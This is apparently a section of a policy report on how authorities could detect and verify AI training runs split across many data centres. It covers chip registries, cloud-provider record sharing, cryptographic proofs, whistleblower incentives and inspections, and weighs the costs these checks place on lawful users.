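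*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) for the research institute RAND, divides the checking of AI treaties in a similar way. They point out that a rule-breaker will choose whichever check is easiest to get past, so the weakest check limits the whole system. They describe six kinds of evidence. Three come from people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence services) and could be available quickly. The other three come from security features in chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. These three need much more research before anyone could rely on them against a determined state.

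| Evidence | Task it helps with | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | Finding large data centres | Available |
| Purchase records | Finding hardware | Exist, but scattered |
| Chip registry | Finding hardware | Proposal |
| Location checks built into chips | Finding hardware | Proposal |
| One cloud company's customer records | Linking, and estimating the total | Exist |
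| Records shared between cloud companies | Linking, and estimating the total | Mostly a proposal |
| Whistleblowers | All three | Reward programmes exist in other fields |
| Inspections | All three | Possible wherever inspectors have access |
| Developers' own training records | Proving the total | Exist, but outsiders can't yet verify them reliably |
| Cryptographic proof of a run's compute | Proving the total | Design on paper |

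### Finding the hardware

Rahman notes that the largest data centres use too much land and electricity to be hidden. But electricity use doesn't show what the machines are doing, and it helps little with small sites. Ansari found no published figures on how often an authority would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips more than buildings. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a registry could record each chip at the factory and every time it changes owner. Owners would have to declare the chips they already have. Inspectors could start counting those chips and installing cameras now, in any country that lets them in.

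Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. Suppose a registry lists 4 million chips and inspectors check a random sample to see whether each one is where its owner says. If 1% of the chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a chance of

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

of including at least one of them. Smaller diversions are harder to find. The public run of 10^25 FLOP estimated earlier would need about 2,800 chips, or 0.07% of the registry, and the inspectors would have to check about 4,300 chips for the same 95% chance. One missing chip would also prove little, because chips break and owners make clerical mistakes.

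Authorities could also check a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a message that only it can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond through fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away by cable. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further. The method depends on the key staying secret, and Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection first. According to Rahman, chips now in use lack these checks, and owners can't add them unless the chip already has suitable built-in software. Many older chips would therefore remain outside the system throughout their useful lives.

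Checking purchase records doesn't require new chips. A company that buys thousands of AI chips leaves records of orders, payments and deliveries, even if it sends the chips to forty addresses. Investigators already search such records for signs of money laundering. Chips that change hands abroad would be harder to trace. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but Ansari notes that the controls themselves provide no way to check where a chip goes after the sale.

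### Linking the sites to one run

A cloud company can fairly easily link a customer's jobs if they all run in its data centres. Providers already record each customer's chips, hours and network traffic for billing and maintenance. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and others, finds that linking jobs becomes difficult when a customer uses several providers, because nobody has all the records. The records also leave out developers who use their own chips.

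*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that cloud companies, like banks, should have to know who their customers are. Each company would keep a running total of the compute used by every large customer and issue a warning when it reached, for example, 50% and 80% of a threshold. In the example with four cloud companies, each provides 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 75% of the EU's threshold, so all four would issue the first warning and none the second. If they sent their warnings to one office, it could add up the figures and find the total of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. But if ten companies each provided 3 × 10^24 FLOP, none would issue a warning. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a developer would struggle to find more than ten providers with enough capacity, and would find it even harder to use them all without anyone noticing.

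*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for combining the records. It assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, and that these companies keep the necessary records, identify their customers, and share information about large jobs. It also assumes that a developer will not want to spend more than about 18 months on a run.

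1. A provider compares each job's total compute, speed and internal network speed with set limits. A job that exceeds any of the three might be training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24 on compute, which is low enough to catch the pieces of a larger run.
2. A program takes all of a customer's possible training jobs and adds together those that follow one another. It also adds together jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data.
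3. If a combined total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within a few years, the authority inspects the jobs.

Seferis and Fist conclude that an authority could probably detect a training run split up to avoid regulation. They base this on reasoning and did not test the detection method on real records. So far, providers share only some of the information the method requires.

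They also say that the method fails when the parts can train with almost no contact. They considered this unlikely at frontier scale because the experiments they knew of used only four servers with eight chips each. Covenant-72B has since gone far beyond that, though it is still well below frontier scale.

The data limit in the second step is hard to set. Seferis and Fist would start from the amount that ordinary data parallelism sends and reduce it by a "few orders of magnitude". In the earlier worked example, with 70 billion parameters, ordinary data parallelism sends 140 petabytes from each site. A limit of a thousandth of that would be 140 terabytes, but DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers sends only 70 terabytes, so the program wouldn't link the sites. A limit of 14 terabytes would link them, but it would also flag more customers who move large amounts of data for other reasons.

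The method sorts jobs by customer, so it would also miss a run by twenty universities with separate accounts, unless somebody told the authority about their joint project. Kryś and colleagues suggest looking at how much data sites exchange and with which internet addresses. This could link different customers, but they expect it to be difficult unless cloud companies share what they know.

A related method is to look for the patterns of power use, network traffic and chip activity that are typical of training. In one test described by Ansari, a program identified AI training correctly 95% of the time across ten types of model, but the customers were not trying to disguise anything. Accuracy also falls when a run is spread over several providers, which is the case that matters here.

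Evidence from inside a site is much stronger than any of these statistical signs. The operator of a DiLoCo site has the shared schedule and needs to know where to send the updates. An inspector or employee with access to one site may therefore be able to identify other sites.

### Proving the total

An authority often doesn't need an exact figure. In the example, the cloud companies' bills would show that 10,000 H100s ran for 90 days. At full speed, these chips would perform 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Since utilisation is usually between 20% and 60%, the real total is probably between 1.6 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25. That whole range is above the EU's threshold, and the chips would not reach California's even at full speed. The authority needs better evidence only when a threshold falls within the range.

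A developer's own records, including the training program, logs and intermediate versions of the model, could show that the parts belong together. A verifier could repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run and check whether the results match the records. This requires a computer that both sides trust. Researchers also still need to develop tests for detecting forged records, according to Baker and colleagues.

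A match shows that the declared work took place, but a developer who wants to stay below a threshold would leave work out of the declaration. Scher and Thiergart therefore discuss accounting for all the chip-hours at a site, to show that too few remain for a prohibited run. Suppose a data centre with 5,000 H100s has 10.8 million chip-hours in 90 days, and inspectors can confirm the use of 10 million. At 40% utilisation, the remaining 800,000 hours are enough for about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, far below a limit of 10^25. But nine such data centres, each with the same number of unexplained hours, could together have exceeded the limit. An authority concerned about split runs therefore has to add up the unexplained hours across sites, as well as the declared work.

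Counters inside the chips could reduce those gaps. An H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a developer could prove that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train while keeping its parameters and training text secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training step from proofs that need less computation and certify some property of the training or the finished model.

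Quick proofs of the second kind have made good progress. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the developer first commits to a model by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its parameters. An auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For the parts of the calculation that the team tested, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These times don't depend on how long the training lasted, because the proof covers only the finished model. For the same reason, the proof can't establish how much compute the developer used or how many sites took part.

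Proving every step of a training run is still far too slow. One existing system takes about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion parameters, and it covers only changes to a small part added to the model. At that speed, a run with a million steps would take about eight years to prove.

In June 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposed checking random training steps. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the text, the starting parameters and the model's design. During training, it publishes fingerprints of intermediate results, while a separate device records the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks some steps, and the developer has to prove that they match the fingerprints and the recorded traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would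 add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, and that a working demonstration is about three years away. They haven't built the whole system, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs split across several data centres, though they expect to add these later without starting again.

### Two views of how serious the problem is

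Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing, told Transformer for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that the worries about split runs are exaggerated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across many sites, so a government can track their purchases. Cloud companies know who rents large amounts of computing, and sharing their records could expose customers who divide a run among several providers. The article says a secret network would also be hard to build, because each data centre would still be large and the cables between them would require visible construction work. It adds that reinforcement learning may weaken these arguments because it needs less communication.

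Rahman concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using only sites too small to require registration under any proposed rule. Rahman puts the hardware cost at $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

These figures cover only hardware, not staff, electricity or buildings. They come from the simulator described earlier, which extrapolates far beyond the small experiments it was fitted to. Rahman also allows up to two years for a run. The resulting models would be weaker than the totals suggest. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model only as good as one from an efficient single-site run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4.

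The two views mostly concern runs of different sizes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Heim and Pilz were discussing frontier models, the largest of which now take nearly 10^27 FLOP. In Rahman's figures, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP costs more than 120 times as much as one of 10^25. Very few organisations could afford the larger run, and buying that much hardware would attract attention. But a great many companies could afford the $31 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP, and a list of a dozen owners would miss nearly all of them. The problem is therefore much more serious for a treaty with a low, fixed limit than for a law about the newest models.

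The argument about cables has also weakened. Covenant AI trained its model over existing internet connections, so a run of that size requires no construction that anyone could notice. But nobody has shown that a run of 10^25 FLOP works under Rahman's conditions, let alone in secret. Heim is also a co-author of the RAND paper, which acknowledges that decentralised training makes hidden sites harder for inspectors to find. It proposes relying more on whistleblowers and on tracking chips.

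### Why more sites mean more witnesses

Splitting a run makes each site less conspicuous but gives the developer more to conceal. Each site needs a building, an electricity contract, chip deliveries, and technicians to install and repair the chips. The developer also has to buy more chips in total, because split training is less efficient. Any supplier, landlord or technician might notice something suspicious.

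Suppose each site has a 0.5% chance per month of coming to an authority's attention. With 10 sites operating for 24 months, or 240 site-months, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.995^240 ≈ 70%.

A developer who uses 40 sites to finish in 6 months has the same 240 site-months and the same 70% risk. The 0.5% figure is invented, and real risks are not independent, but the example shows why a shorter run with more sites isn't necessarily safer for the developer.

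Large projects already involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, not including the people who built the data centres. Not all of them would know enough to report anything, since a technician at one small site may not know that it is part of a larger run. AI systems are also taking over some of the engineering, so future projects may need fewer people.

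Authorities can encourage reporting by offering financial rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information. According to Rahman, the US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Neither scheme covers unreported training runs.

Rahman rated six countermeasures by how well they would work against private actors and against states. The ratings are one author's judgement and are not based on tests.

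| Countermeasure | Against private actors | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Registration of sites with a lot of memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

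Rahman recommends the first four. Whistleblowers are rated low against states because insiders in another country are hard to reach. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, but they assume the state has agreed to let inspectors meet its employees regularly and in person.

### The burden on lawful users

Computing records can reveal a company's plans, such as when it is preparing a new model and how large the model will be. Cloud contracts normally prevent the provider from looking at what a customer does, and a reporting scheme can respect this by using only totals. Seferis and Fist would also replace customers' names with code numbers. But to link jobs at different cloud companies, the scheme must use the same code for a customer everywhere, so the office that assigns the codes would know how much computing every large customer buys.

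False alarms are another burden. Suppose cloud companies run 100,000 large jobs a year, and 100 of them are training runs that the law covers. A program that misclassifies 5% of covered runs and 5% of other jobs would find 95 of the 100 runs, but it would also flag about 5,000 other jobs. About 98% of the flagged jobs would therefore fall outside the law. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer runs, and argue that too few companies are large enough for the added burden to matter. That is reasonable for jobs near the frontier, but less so as the compute thresholds fall and the scheme starts to include universities, hospitals and film studios.

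Baker and colleagues would limit checks to computing on the scale of thousands of chips running for several months, partly so that governments can't use the checks to watch everyone else. But Scher and Thiergart warn that if treaties ban large runs, violators will split them up, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres too. The better split training works, the more lawful users an authority has to monitor to find a hidden run.

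Some of the technology could also be misused. If a chip stops working unless an authority renews its licence, whoever controls the licences can shut down a rival's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown.

### When another state will not share its records

In the earlier example of four countries, a company in Northland trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of it in each country. If Westland refuses to share any records, Southland can still inspect its own site and use the model's size and the planned amount of text to estimate the run's total compute, including Westland's part. Southland can't confirm that Westland did its share, but a worldwide limit could apply to the planned total.

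A country that hosts no part of the run has much less evidence. Sales and customs records may show roughly how many chips Westland has, but that number can rarely rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP. About 800 H100s can perform that much computation in a year at 40% utilisation, and many countries have more than that for ordinary purposes. Satellites can find Westland's large data centres but can't show what they compute. Intelligence services might learn more from intercepted messages or from people involved in the project, but they may be unwilling to reveal how they know. Other governments would then have to trust the claim without being able to check it.

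If Westland has joined a treaty, the other members can ask it to explain, then demand an inspection. Rahman points out that the United States and Russia used to inspect each other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets members demand an inspection of a suspected site, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no member has ever used this right. A treaty could treat refusing an inspection as a breach, so the other members wouldn't have to prove what happened at the site. If Westland has not joined, it has no duty to answer, and other countries can only decide how much suspicion justifies withholding chips or imposing sanctions.
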